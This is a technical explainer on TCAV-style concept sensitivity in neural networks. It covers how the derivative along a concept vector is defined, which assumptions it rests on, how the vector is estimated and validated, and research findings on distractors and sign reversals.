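# Concept sensitivity as a directional derivative: measuring how a network's output changes along a concept vector

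## The derivative and the assumptions behind it

Concept sensitivity measures how a neural network's output responds to a small change in the network's internal state along a direction that represents a human concept, such as "striped". It is the slope of the output along that direction, calculated for one particular input. Interpretability researchers use it to help explain why trained networks produce the outputs they do. The best-known version is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* with the example of how much an image classifier's "zebra" score depends on stripes.

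### Layers, activations and logits

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, the brightness values of the pixels, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies a simple function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is the activation at that layer. We can treat it as a vector, a, in a space with one dimension for each number.

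The last layer produces one raw score per class, called the logit, and a further function turns the logits into probabilities. Sensitivity is usually computed on the logit. In related work, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives a reason for this choice: a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) instead defines the same sensitivity on the predicted probability, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable.

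For a function of one variable, the derivative is the slope of the graph. A logit depends on many numbers and has a slope for each of them, called a partial derivative. It measures how fast the logit changes when that number changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. The gradient, written ∇, is the list of all these partial derivatives.

We split the network at one layer. The part up to and including that layer is g, so an input x has the activation a = g(x). The part after it is the head, h, so the logit is h(a). The split can be at any layer. *E-TCAV* (2026) calls it arbitrary, since it need not match the traditional line between a "feature extractor" and a "classifier". But a different split gives a different activation and a different head, and usually a different sensitivity for the same picture and concept.

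### The slope along a concept

Let v be a vector of length one in the activation space that stands for "striped". Kim and colleagues obtain one by training a linear classifier to tell the activations of striped images from those of random images, though other recipes exist. The concept sensitivity of the logit at input x is

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

The limit is the ordinary derivative, with the step taken in the direction of v. The dot product on the right gives the same number with less work, by multiplying each partial derivative by the matching entry of v and adding the results.

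For example, suppose a made-up head takes only two activation values and computes h(a) = a₁² − 0.75a₂, so its gradient is (2a₁, −0.75). Let the concept vector be v = (0.6, 0.8). For an input with activation (1, 2), the gradient is (2, −0.75), so S = 2 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = +0.6. The ratio in the limit definition approaches this value: it is 0.636 for a step of 0.1 along v and 0.6036 for a step of 0.01. For another input, with activation (0, 2), the gradient is (0, −0.75) and S = −0.6. The sign changes even though the head and the concept vector are the same, so a sensitivity is specific to the input at which it is computed.

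A sensitivity of +0.6 means that, near this activation, a small movement along v raises the logit at a rate of 0.6 per unit of distance, so a step of 0.01 adds about 0.006. At −0.6, the same step subtracts about 0.006. The sensitivity is a rate, so +0.6 does not mean that 60% of the zebra score comes from stripes. Nor does it mean that the picture contains stripes, since a photo of a plain grey horse could have a positive sensitivity to them. The size of the sensitivity also depends on how large the activations at that layer tend to be, so comparing raw values between layers is risky.

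The gradient points in the direction in which the logit increases fastest, and S(x) is the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between it and v. Li explains in *Detecting Concepts* that the sign of S(x) depends only on that angle, and is positive below 90 degrees and negative above. At exactly 90 degrees the logit is flat along v, even if it is steep in other directions.

### Pixels and concepts

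A saliency map applies the same calculus to the network's input. Simonyan and colleagues took the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel of one image and displayed the absolute values as a picture. Bright spots mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. Each value is the absolute value of a directional derivative of the whole network h(g(x)), in the direction that brightens that pixel and leaves all others unchanged. Concept sensitivity instead uses a direction in activation space, which can involve thousands of activations at once.

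A saliency map for a zebra photo might highlight the animal's flank without showing whether colour, texture or shape mattered there. *Concept-based explanations*, a set of university lecture slides by Chen, Covert and Lee (2022), uses this gap to motivate concept methods. Concept sensitivity gives a signed number for "striped" but loses the location that a saliency map provides. Kim and colleagues also criticised saliency maps because each one covers a single picture, so a person has to look through many before concluding anything about a class, and because the user can't control which concept the map picks up.

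The other part of their method came from linear probes. A probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer, without changing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained probes to predict an image's class from different layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the deepest layer they probed. They also noted that a probe could be trained to detect factors other than the class. Kim and colleagues trained probes for concepts chosen by the user, then went beyond probing by differentiating the logit in the direction given by the probe's weights. To describe a whole class, they defined the TCAV score as the share of the class's inputs whose concept sensitivity is positive. For example, if 80 of 100 zebra photos have S(x) > 0 for "striped",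 the score is 0.8.

### Encoded and used

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses that concept for its prediction. The linear classifier's accuracy is evidence that the concept is encoded, but testing whether the network uses it requires the concept sensitivity. High accuracy alone doesn't show use, because a network may encode information that it doesn't use.

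Networks can carry information that their output doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example, a network that adds three whole numbers i, j and k. Its hidden layer holds three values, a₁ = i + j, a₂ = i + j + k and a₃ = k, and its output is a₂. A probe can read k perfectly from a₃, but the head multiplies a₃ by zero, so the sensitivity along v = (0, 0, 1) is 0.

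The same thing happens in trained networks. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a version of the data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model of the same design trained on an equally large sample of the ordinary data. Guessing gives 50%. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When models of this design started from random word vectors, accuracy was about 61%.

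In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) took the opposite approach and removed information from BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They deleted from its last layer the directions that linear classifiers could use to detect a given grammatical property. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy (always guessing the more common answer gives 59%). Deleting that information left word prediction accuracy at 94%, if anything slightly higher than before. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information cut it from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Word prediction therefore depended heavily on some readable properties and hardly at all on others, and probe accuracy did not predict which across the six properties studied.

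Their suggested explanation for the phrase markers is that BERT may use them only in earlier layers. If so, "used" has to mean used by the head, from the chosen layer onwards. A sensitivity near zero at a late layer does not rule out that earlier layers use the concept.

Almost any direction in activation space has a nonzero sensitivity, including meaningless ones, and Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of images will yield a concept vector. If a vector fails to separate striped from unstriped images, there is little reason to call it "striped", even when S(x) along it is large. High probe accuracy is weak evidence that the vector represents the concept if the probe is very flexible, because an expressive enough probe can score well by exploiting noise, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

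### Five assumptions

By itself, S(x) is a fact about h, a and v. To read it as "more stripes would raise the zebra score", one has to assume that:

1. the head is differentiable at the activation a;
2. one direction v represents the concept for all inputs;
3. v points the way activations move when the concept changes in the input;
4. the slope at a holds beyond a tiny step;
5. the moved activation is one that real inputs could produce.

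Differentiability is the least troublesome assumption. A ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Activations usually don't fall exactly on such points, and Schnoor and colleagues mainly require that the gradients exist with probability one. When an activation does fall on one, software follows a convention, such as counting the slope there as 0.

Using a single direction for every input requires a much stronger assumption. Crabbé and van der Schaar imagine a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Training teaches the network to separate the four classes but doesn't require it to group the two striped ones. Suppose tigers and zebras are at opposite corners of a square in activation space, with lions and cows at the other two. A straight line can separate any two of the classes, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the unstriped ones.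 The direction that adds stripes to a lion might then remove them from a zebra. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept as a region, which may consist of several clusters, instead of a vector.

Even when a single direction can represent the concept, the analyst may pick the wrong one. In the adding network above, raising k by one moves the activation by (0, 1, 1), since a₂ and a₃ both go up. Along that direction, scaled to length one, the sensitivity is about 0.71. The vector (0, 0, 1) also separates high k from low k perfectly, but the sensitivity along it is 0. An analyst who relied on it would conclude that the output doesn't depend on k, even though the output is i + j + k. Linear classifiers are prone to a similar error in practice. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) found that the classifiers' weights also respond to "distractors", signals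 in the data that are unrelated to the concept but help to separate the examples.

The slope can be misleading over a larger step. In the two-value head, the sensitivity at the activation (0, 2) is −0.6, so a step of length 2 along v should lower the logit by 1.2. It actually raises the logit by 0.24, because the squared term outweighs the initial decrease. Chen and colleagues list this as a drawback of TCAV, noting that sensitivity to small changes may not be meaningful. Whether this is a problem depends on how much the head curves between the starting point and a realistic change in the concept, and the derivative doesn't measure that curvature.

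The last assumption is that a step along v stays within the region of activation space that real inputs occupy. That region is probably small, and training does little to make the head behave sensibly outside it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for parts of a network that are inactive on natural activations and become active only when a researcher intervenes. An intervention can then produce the expected output by a route the network never normally takes. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that in a real network there is no ground truth about which interventions succeed for the right reason. Both papers are about finite changes, but a derivative can have the same problem because v may point out of the region that real activations occupy. However small the step, the derivative then describes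 how the head behaves just outside that region.

Researchers can at least check how far altered activations are from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) made this comparison in the language model Gemma 3. The altered vectors were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long as the originals, while natural activations at the same positions mostly differed from one another in length by factors of 0.90 to 1.11. Alterations at a neighbouring position in the text were about as far from natural activations but had a markedly different effect on the confidence the model stated, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the result.

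## Finding the concept vector

The formula S(x) = ∇h(a)·v requires a concept vector v, which an analyst has to estimate from examples. The common estimation methods often lead to similar conclusions about a network, but they can differ even on whether a concept raises or lowers the output.

### From examples to a vector

The analyst first collects concept examples, such as photos of striped objects, and reference examples. Kim and colleagues suggest random photos for the reference set. Because the examples define the concept, it need not be one of the classes the network learned. Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with only 30 concept images from a search engine. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, recommend at least 60, because their vectors reliably separated concept images from random ones above that number.

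The network then processes every example, and the analyst records the activation at the chosen layer. In many image networks, a layer produces a grid of positions with a list of values, called channels, at each position. The usual procedure joins these values into one vector. For the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, this vector has 100,352 entries.

The next step is to find a direction that separates the two groups of activations. Logistic regression models the probability that an activation a comes from a concept example as σ(w·a + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting it means choosing the weights w and the offset b that make the known labels most probable. A linear support vector machine (SVM) instead chooses the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups, with a penalty for examples that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. In both cases the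 boundary is flat and w is perpendicular to it, so w serves as the classifier vector. According to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026), the original TCAV software used an SVM by default, and the official code also offers logistic regression.

The difference of means needs no classifier. The analyst subtracts the average activation of the reference examples from that of the concept examples. Schnoor and colleagues trace its use for concept vectors to work by Martin and Weller in 2019.

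A vector perpendicular to the boundary can point either way, so the analyst has to choose the direction that leads towards the concept examples. The opposite choice reverses the sign of every sensitivity and would turn a TCAV score of 0.8 into 0.2. Dividing the chosen vector w by its length gives v. Without this scaling, doubling w would double every sensitivity even though the direction had not changed.

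More than one direction can separate the concept examples from the reference examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted logistic regressions for 148 object concepts in ResNet50, each with 50 concept examples and 50 reference examples. All of them separated their training examples perfectly, which is easy with so few points in so many dimensions. Without a penalty on large weights, the fit then keeps improving as the weights grow, so no finite solution is best and the direction depends on the fitting algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, approaches the SVM's direction in such cases, while Adam, a popular variant, produced clearly different weights.

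### What the derivative needs

Suppose we could fade stripes into a photo gradually, and let c be the amount of stripes. As c increases, the activation moves along a path, and the chain rule gives the effect on the logit:

dh/dc = ∇h(a) · da/dc

Here da/dc describes how fast and in what direction the activation moves as stripes appear. The sensitivity S(x) has the same form as dh/dc, with v in place of da/dc. If v is da/dc scaled to length one, then S(x) has the same sign as dh/dc and equals it divided by the length of da/dc.

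No other direction is safe for every head. Let u be the unit vector along da/dc, and write v = αu + βw, where w is a unit vector perpendicular to u. Then

S(x) = α ∇h(a)·u + β ∇h(a)·w

The second term is unrelated to the concept's effect. A slightly misdirected v has little effect on the result if the logit is nearly flat along w, but if the logit is steep along w, the second term can outweigh the first and reverse the sign of the measured sensitivity.

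Scaling to unit length also discards the length of da/dc. Two concepts may have equal sensitivities even though adding one moves the activation a hundred times as far as adding the other, and so changes the logit a hundred times as much. Ranking concepts by S(x) therefore compares their effects per unit of distance in activation space, and this ranking may differ from one based on how much each concept typically changes the logit.

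### A distractor can reverse the sign

A classifier's weights only have to make w·a a good predictor of whether the concept is present. A layer with two values shows how far this can lead from da/dc:

a₁ = s + d  
a₂ = d

Here s is the strength of the concept, and d is a distractor, such as background brightness, that varies from image to image regardless of s. A striped image with s = 1 and d = 3 has the activation (4, 3), and an unstriped one with s = 0 and d = 5 has (5, 5). The unstriped image has the larger a₁, so a₁ alone would rank it as more striped. The difference a₁ − a₂ equals s for every image, which gives 1 for the striped image and 0 for the unstriped one. A good classifier vector is therefore close to (1, −1), where the negative weight on a₂ cancels the distractor.

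Raising s by one adds one to a₁ and leaves a₂ unchanged, so the activation moves along (1, 0). Suppose the head computes the logit h = a₁ + 2a₂, whose gradient is (1, 2). The sensitivity along (1, 0) is +1, which is correct because h = s + 3d. Along the classifier vector (1, −1), the sensitivity is 1 − 2 = −1, or about −0.71 after scaling the vector to unit length. An analyst who used this vector would wrongly conclude that the concept lowers the logit.

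A step along (1, −1) corresponds to s rising by two and d falling by one. The change in the concept adds two to the logit and the change in the distractor subtracts three, so the derivative is −1. This is correct for the direction (1, −1), but that direction mixes a change in the concept with a change in the distractor.

Pahde and colleagues analyse an example of the same form, with independent noise added to both values. If the distractor has variance V and the noise has variance σ², the preferred weights are proportional to (1, −V/(V + σ²)). When V is 0.5 and σ² is 0.05, the weights are about (1, −0.91) and the unscaled sensitivity for our head is −0.82. When V is still 0.5 but σ² is also 0.5, the weights are (1, −0.5) and the sensitivity is zero. The concept's true effect on the logit is +1 in both cases.

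### Predicting activations from labels

Fitting a classifier amounts to predicting the label from the activation. Pahde and colleagues propose running the regression the other way and predicting each activation value from the label. With t for the concept label, the solution is

v ∝ cov(a, t) / var(t)

where cov(a, t) lists the covariance of each activation value with the label. In the two-value example a₂ is unrelated to the concept, so its entry is zero, and the method recovers (1, 0). They call the result a pattern-based vector, a term they take from brain-imaging research, where classifier weights raise the same difficulty. For yes-or-no labels it reduces to the difference of means.

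The difference of means and logistic regression also respond in opposite ways to the scale of the activations. If one dimension of the activations is multiplied by 1,000, the concept moves the activations 1,000 times further in that dimension, and the difference of means grows by the same factor. The corresponding weight in an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks by a factor of 1,000, which keeps the product of weight and activation the same. Rescaling the activations before fitting reduces this problem. Pahde and colleagues found that it brought classifier vectors closer to the true direction, although the difference of means was still closer.

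In another constructed case, the correct sensitivity was zero. A linear model had the weights (1, −1), and the concept moved the data along (1, 1), at a right angle to the weights, so the output did not depend on the concept. As the distractor's direction rotated, the sensitivity along the difference-of-means vector stayed at zero, while the sensitivity along the classifier vector rose and fell with the distractor's angle.

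Averaging removes a distractor only if the distractor is unrelated to the label in the chosen examples. Suppose that in the two-value example, d is 0.5 lower on average in the concept examples than in the reference examples. The difference of means is then (0.5, −0.5), which has the same direction as the classifier vector and gives the same wrong sign.

To test the method on trained networks, Pahde and colleagues needed to know da/dc, so they made pairs of images with and without a concept. They used photos of skin lesions with timestamps pasted on, X-rays of hands that were artificially brightened, and synthetic birds. The difference between the two activations in a pair gives the true direction for that image. They averaged the cosine similarity between each estimated vector and these true directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. At all 13 convolutional layers of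 VGG16, an image classifier, the difference of means was closer to the true directions than the SVM vector on every data set. The SVM vector was better at telling which images contained the concept, which is what an SVM is trained to do.

### FunnyBirds and the sign of "wing"

A vector closer to da/dc should also give better sensitivities, but for most networks the true sensitivities are unknown. Pahde and colleagues addressed this with FunnyBirds, a framework for generating images of birds from interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. They defined each of ten classes by one part. Four classes had yellow beaks of different shapes, and the other six had wings in one of two shapes and one of three colours (red, green or blue). The other parts were random, so a network could tell the classes apart only by the defining part. They generated 500 training and 100 test images per class,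 and trained VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0.

For each class, they computed the TCAV score for its defining part at the last convolutional layer, then averaged the scores' distances from 0.5 over the classes. The maximum average is 0.5, which means that all images within each class had sensitivities of the same sign. The difference of means reached 0.5 in all three networks. Classifier vectors, fitted with SVMs and with logistic, ridge and lasso regression, reached it in ResNet18 but fell short in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0.

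For the classes defined by a wing, Pahde and colleagues mapped the products that add up to the sensitivity over each image. With the difference-of-means vector in VGG16, the positive contributions were concentrated on the wing. With the SVM vector, noise in other parts of the image produced negative contributions that outweighed the positive ones, making the total negative. Taken at face value, a negative total means that the wing counts against the class it defines. In ResNet18, the contributions were positive across the whole 7-by-7 grid, even where there was no wing, so all the vectors got perfect scores in that network without locating the concept.

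The score is rough because it ignores which side of 0.5 a result falls on, so a class whose images all had the wrong sign would count as a complete success. The task is also easier than most, since each part defines a class. A vector that pointed towards the typical activation of that class would probably score well even if it didn't isolate the wing.

Pahde and colleagues put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma photos in a skin-lesion data set, so that networks learned to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They then trained the networks further with a penalty on S(x)², which pushes the sensitivity along v towards zero. If v doesn't match the timestamp direction, the penalty reduces sensitivity to something else and the networks keep relying on the timestamp. They repeated the experiment on hand X-rays, where the shortcut was extra brightness in one age group. The table shows accuracy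 for VGG16.

| Vector used in the penalty | Skin photos, clean | Skin photos, all with timestamps | X-rays, clean | X-rays, all brightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 28% | 78% | 50% |
| SVM | 81% | 36% | 69% | 70% |
| Difference of means | 80% | 69% | 78% | 75% |

In ResNet18, however, a logistic-regression vector did better than the difference of means on the brightened X-rays, at 74% against 67%. On the skin photos with timestamps, the difference of means raised that network's accuracy from 54% to 73% but lowered its accuracy on clean photos from 84% to 76%. The choice of vector made little difference to accuracy for sticking plasters, a real artefact in the same collection of skin photos.

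### Where the methods agree

In larger networks, classifier vectors and differences of means often point in fairly similar directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared SVM vectors with FastCAV, their method, which subtracts the mean of all the examples from the mean of the concept examples. The overall mean lies on the line between the two group means, so FastCAV and the difference of means give the same unit vector. Across seven image networks, the average cosine similarity between FastCAV and SVM vectors was between 0.81 and 0.90. FastCAV was also about 46 times faster on average. In ResNet50, it took about 1 second per vector, compared with 135 seconds for the SVM.

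The agreement has a partial explanation in theory. Under standard assumptions, the best linear boundary between two groups has the normal vector

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ_r)

where μ_c and μ_r are the mean activations of the concept and reference examples and Σ is the covariance within the groups, which records how activation values vary together. This is Fisher's linear discriminant. If the activations vary equally in all directions, Σ⁻¹ changes only the length, and the classifier vector is the difference of means. Schmalwasser and colleagues add that in very high dimensions most examples help to fix the SVM's boundary, which brings the SVM close to Fisher's solution. They acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. The distractor example violates them, because d moves a₁ and a₂ together and so the activations vary far more along (1, 1) than along (1, −1).

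Two concept vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.84, the figure for ResNet50, can still give sensitivities of opposite sign. If one unit vector has a component of 0.84 along another, it has a component of about 0.54 at right angles to it. The sign flips if the logit's slope in that perpendicular direction is opposite in sign to its slope along the other vector and more than about 1.5 times as steep. The choice of random images can matter more than the choice of method, though. In ResNet50, SVM vectors for the same concept fitted with different random images had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40, compared with 0.82 for FastCAV vectors.

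FastCAV and SVM vectors mostly give similar TCAV scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated an analysis of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, for the class "ladybug". With both kinds of vector, "polka-dotted" and "striped" mattered more than "zigzagged", and "polka-dotted" mattered most in the early layers. They suspect that the stripes are blades of grass in the photos. In a test on the class "lionfish", the score for stripes was 0.78 with FastCAV and 0.73 with an SVM.

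Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared methods of finding a "dog" vector by computing each vector's TCAV score for all 1,000 classes that ResNet50 can recognise, using photos of dogs as inputs. Whichever method produced the vector, about 70% of the sensitivities were positive for dog breeds, compared with close to 50% for most other classes. Scores from different methods were correlated across the classes and differed mainly by a small constant shift. The shift largely disappeared when they summed each channel over all positions in the image before fitting, which gives the vector one weight per channel, so the dog's position doesn't matter.

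Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is right, since both could pick up the same distractor. The dog result is more persuasive because the sensitivities were higher for dog breeds than for unrelated classes. But this is a fairly lenient check, and a vector for "furry animal outdoors" might pass it too.

### The case for classifier vectors

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that classifier vectors and difference-of-means vectors were almost identical when fitted to 10 examples but clearly different with 50. With more data, classifier vectors kept getting better at recognising the concept, while the difference of means hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to averaging, which gives a counterexample very little weight. If 99 of 100 horse photos show grass, the average activation for "horse" will include grass, and the one photo of a horse on a beach barely alters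 it. A classifier can use that photo to reduce the weight on grass.

With 50 examples, classifier vectors did only slightly better than difference-of-means vectors, identifying the concept correctly in 82.9% of test images compared with 80.4%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with random ones, these figures fell to 55.1% and 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Both kinds of vector evidently relied heavily on the background. More training data improved the dog-breed TCAV scores for classifier vectors only slightly.

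Most of this evidence concerns recognition, and Pahde and colleagues agree that classifier vectors may be better for deciding whether a concept is present in an image. When the aim is to find da/dc for a derivative, the argument for the difference of means is stronger, provided that the concept and reference examples are otherwise similar. With large sets of unmatched examples the choice is less clear, so it makes sense to compute the sensitivity with both vectors. If the signs differ, at least one vector reflects something other than the concept.

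### Graded concepts

Some concepts, such as the size of a cell or the contrast in a scan, vary by degree. Splitting examples into "large" and "small" throws away information that a regression can use. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller introduced regression concept vectors in 2018 to explain networks that analyse images of tissue.

With graded labels, too, the analyst can run the regression in either direction, and the choice matters as much as before. Suppose we know the exact value of s for every example in the two-value layer. Predicting s from the activation gives s = a₁ − a₂ and the vector (1, −1). Predicting each activation value from s gives a slope of 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, so the vector is (1, 0). More detailed labels therefore don't remove the distractor problem by themselves. The slopes from the second regression estimate da/dc, averaged over the examples, as long as s and d are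 unrelated and the activations change in proportion to s. If the activations follow a curved path as s changes, the path's direction depends on how much of the concept is already present, and one vector can only approximate it.

### Choosing the reference examples

Every method measures the concept against the reference examples, so what the sensitivity means depends on which examples are used. Suppose the concept examples are close-up photos of striped fabric. If the reference examples are random photos, the two sets differ in fabric, distance and lighting as well as stripes. The sensitivity then describes the effect of moving from a typical photo towards a close-up of striped fabric. If the reference examples are photos of plain fabric taken in the same way, the sensitivity comes much closer to describing the effect of stripes alone.

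Matched references like these are the practical way to keep distractors unrelated to the label, but they take work to collect. Wenkmann and Garreau use random examples because they are easier to get. Random examples are also plentiful, and using more of them makes the vector more stable, since its variance from one random sample to the next is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples. However, a larger sample doesn't correct for a consistent difference between the concept photos and everything else.

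Even with a perfectly matched pair, the concept vector depends on what replaces the concept. Pahde and colleagues removed a bird's defining beak by replacing it with a beak of another design, keeping the rest of the bird the same. The resulting direction runs from other beaks to this one. Pairing the bird with a beakless version of itself would have given a different direction, and possibly a different sensitivity.

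Kim and colleagues deliberately contrast related concepts by using relative vectors. The vectors for brown hair and black hair, for example, are often similar when each concept is trained against random images, because both largely reflect hair. Training the classifier to separate brown hair from black hair instead produces a vector that mostly reflects colour.

A relative sensitivity can be positive even when the sensitivity to each concept, measured against random images, is negative. When concept vectors are differences of means and have not been scaled to unit length, the vector for stripes against dots is the vector for stripes against random images minus the vector for dots against the same random images. The sensitivities subtract in the same way. If they are −0.2 for stripes and −0.7 for dots, the relative sensitivity is +0.5, so replacing dots with stripes would raise the logit.

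With more than two concepts, Kim and colleagues compare images of each concept with a pooled set of images of the others. For example, they compare striped images with a mixture of dotted and meshed ones, so the vector for "striped" depends on which other concepts are included. Adding zigzagged images to the mixture would change the vector, and could change the sensitivity, even with the same striped images and the same network.

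## Checking what the vector stands for and choosing the layer

Even random photos yield a vector, so an analyst needs evidence that a vector labelled "striped" is related to stripes. The usual checks examine how well the vector recognises new examples, which images score highest along it, how similar it is to the vectors for other concepts, and whether it depends on the concept's position in the image. Most of these checks test how well the vector detects the concept, but the sensitivity uses it as a direction of movement, and a vector can work well for one purpose and badly for the other.

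### Accuracy on new examples

Accuracy on the examples used for fitting means little, because a linear classifier can perfectly separate almost any two small sets of activations. Analysts therefore hold some examples back and test the classifier on those. If half of the held-out examples show the concept, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a result near 50% is a clear failure. The network may not encode the concept at this layer, or may encode it in a form that no single direction can capture. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses vectors that reached at least 90% accuracy.

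High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a vector stands for the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed this by fitting vectors without any images of the concept. For "horse", they trained an ordinary classifier and ran it on photos without horses until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them. They then trained a second classifier to separate those 50 false alarms from other horseless photos, and tested it on photos of real horses. Across 148 concepts in ResNet50, the ordinary classifiers averaged 81% accuracy and the classifiers trained on false alarms averaged 74%. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

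The ordinary classifiers must therefore have relied heavily on things that also appear in images without the concept. These seem to have been roads and buildings for "car" and the sky for "building". The experiment probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the second classifier learned from images that the first had picked out, so the two vectors were bound to have something in common. The false alarms for "dog" also seem to have involved features of living animals, which are part of what a dog looks like.

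Besides testing vectors on random backgrounds, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose two other measures. The segmentation score relies on the fact that a linear classifier's output is a sum over positions in the image. The score is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness compares activations before and after a change that leaves the concept in place, such as mirroring the image or replacing the background. If the change moves the activation by Δa, then

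R = 1 − average of |v · Δa| / ‖Δa‖

where ‖Δa‖ is the length of Δa. R equals 1 when the change moves the activation at right angles to v. The table compares the two usual kinds of vector with a kind that they fitted to match the objects' outlines.

| Vector | Accuracy | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Segmentation score | R for new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 83% | 55% | 0.16 | 0.94 |
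| Difference of means | 80% | 54% | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Fitted to outlines | 63% | 59% | 0.23 | 0.99 |

The vectors fitted to outlines lost little accuracy on random backgrounds, but their accuracy was low to begin with. Fitting them also requires images with the objects' outlines marked, and they tend to capture only part of the concept, such as shiny metal for "car".

A high R is easy to get in this layer because it has 100,352 dimensions, and almost any two unrelated directions in a space that large are close to perpendicular. A direction chosen at random would score about 0.997, better than every vector in the table. R is therefore useful only for comparing vectors that also recognise the concept.

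### Sorting unseen images

The analyst computes the cosine similarity between v and the activation of each unseen image, then sorts the images by it. Looking at the sorted images may show what the vector picked up, which an accuracy figure doesn't. The vector fails the check if the top images lack the concept or share something more specific than the concept.

When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues sorted 100 photos containing cars, street scenes with roads and buildings ranked highest with the classifier vector, while close-ups of shiny car parts ranked high with the vector fitted to outlines. Neither ranking closely matches the concept "car". Sorting only photos that contain the concept can't reveal false alarms, so the set should also include photos without it. Images from the middle and bottom of the ranking are also worth checking, because the extremes may be unusual.

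If every horse photo in the collection shows grass, a vector for grass and a vector for horses will rank the photos similarly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that sorting photos exposed such problems less effectively than mapping how much each position in a photo contributed to the classifier's score. Their maps showed that the "building" vector often relied on the upper corners of the photo, presumably to detect sky, which would be hard to notice from a ranking.

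Sorting can also give a numerical measure of how well a vector matches its concept. Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial TCAV*, ranked photos along vectors for "fins", "tail" and "fur", and measured what share of the relevant shark or cat photos each ranking retrieved. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, which gave different reference examples. In VGG16, the "tail" vector retrieved from 18% to 86% of the cat photos, depending on the seed. The "fins" vector retrieved only 18% of the shark photos on average. The reference examples were arrays of random numbers instead of photos, which may have contributed to the poor results.

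Soni and colleagues altered each example slightly in the direction that raised the network's score for the class it predicted, to push the two groups of examples apart. They also averaged the vectors from ten classifiers. Retrieval rose to 77% for "fins" and 81% for "tail", and the range for "tail" narrowed to 62–90%. But the alteration strengthens whatever the network uses to recognise a class, and a vector scores higher on the test when it retrieves that class. The improved "fins" vector may therefore be closer to "shark" than to "fins".

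Soni and colleagues mostly use "robustness" to mean this stability across seeds. They also tested adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make the network misclassify it. The attacked images stayed closer to the new vectors than to the ordinary ones. They present this as protection against attacks, but only the vectors have changed, and the network still misclassifies the attacked images.

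Later theory suggests that using more reference examples is a simpler way to reduce the dependence on the seed. Wenkmann and Garreau showed that the variance of the sensitivity for one input is inversely proportional to the number of reference examples, as is the variance of the vector. The variance of the TCAV score may not fall in the same way, as Schnoor and colleagues also point out.

### The same concept from two datasets

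If a vector represents "rock", fitting it again with different photos of rocks should give roughly the same direction. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried this on a ResNet18 scene classifier. They fitted vectors for 32 concepts using ADE20k, a collection of 19,733 images with labelled objects, then again using Pascal, a similar collection of 10,103 images.

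The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1. For "ceiling" it was 0.27, and for "rock" it was −0.02. Both sets of vectors still detected their concepts well, so a researcher with only one of the datasets would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The ADE20k vectors scored an image with the concept higher than one without it 92% of the time on average, and the Pascal vectors did so 88% of the time.

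Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is a difference in what the datasets contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Some of the disagreement may also be random variation, since SVM vectors for ResNet50 had an average similarity of only 0.40 when just the random images changed. However, the similarity between vectors from the two datasets is much lower than that.

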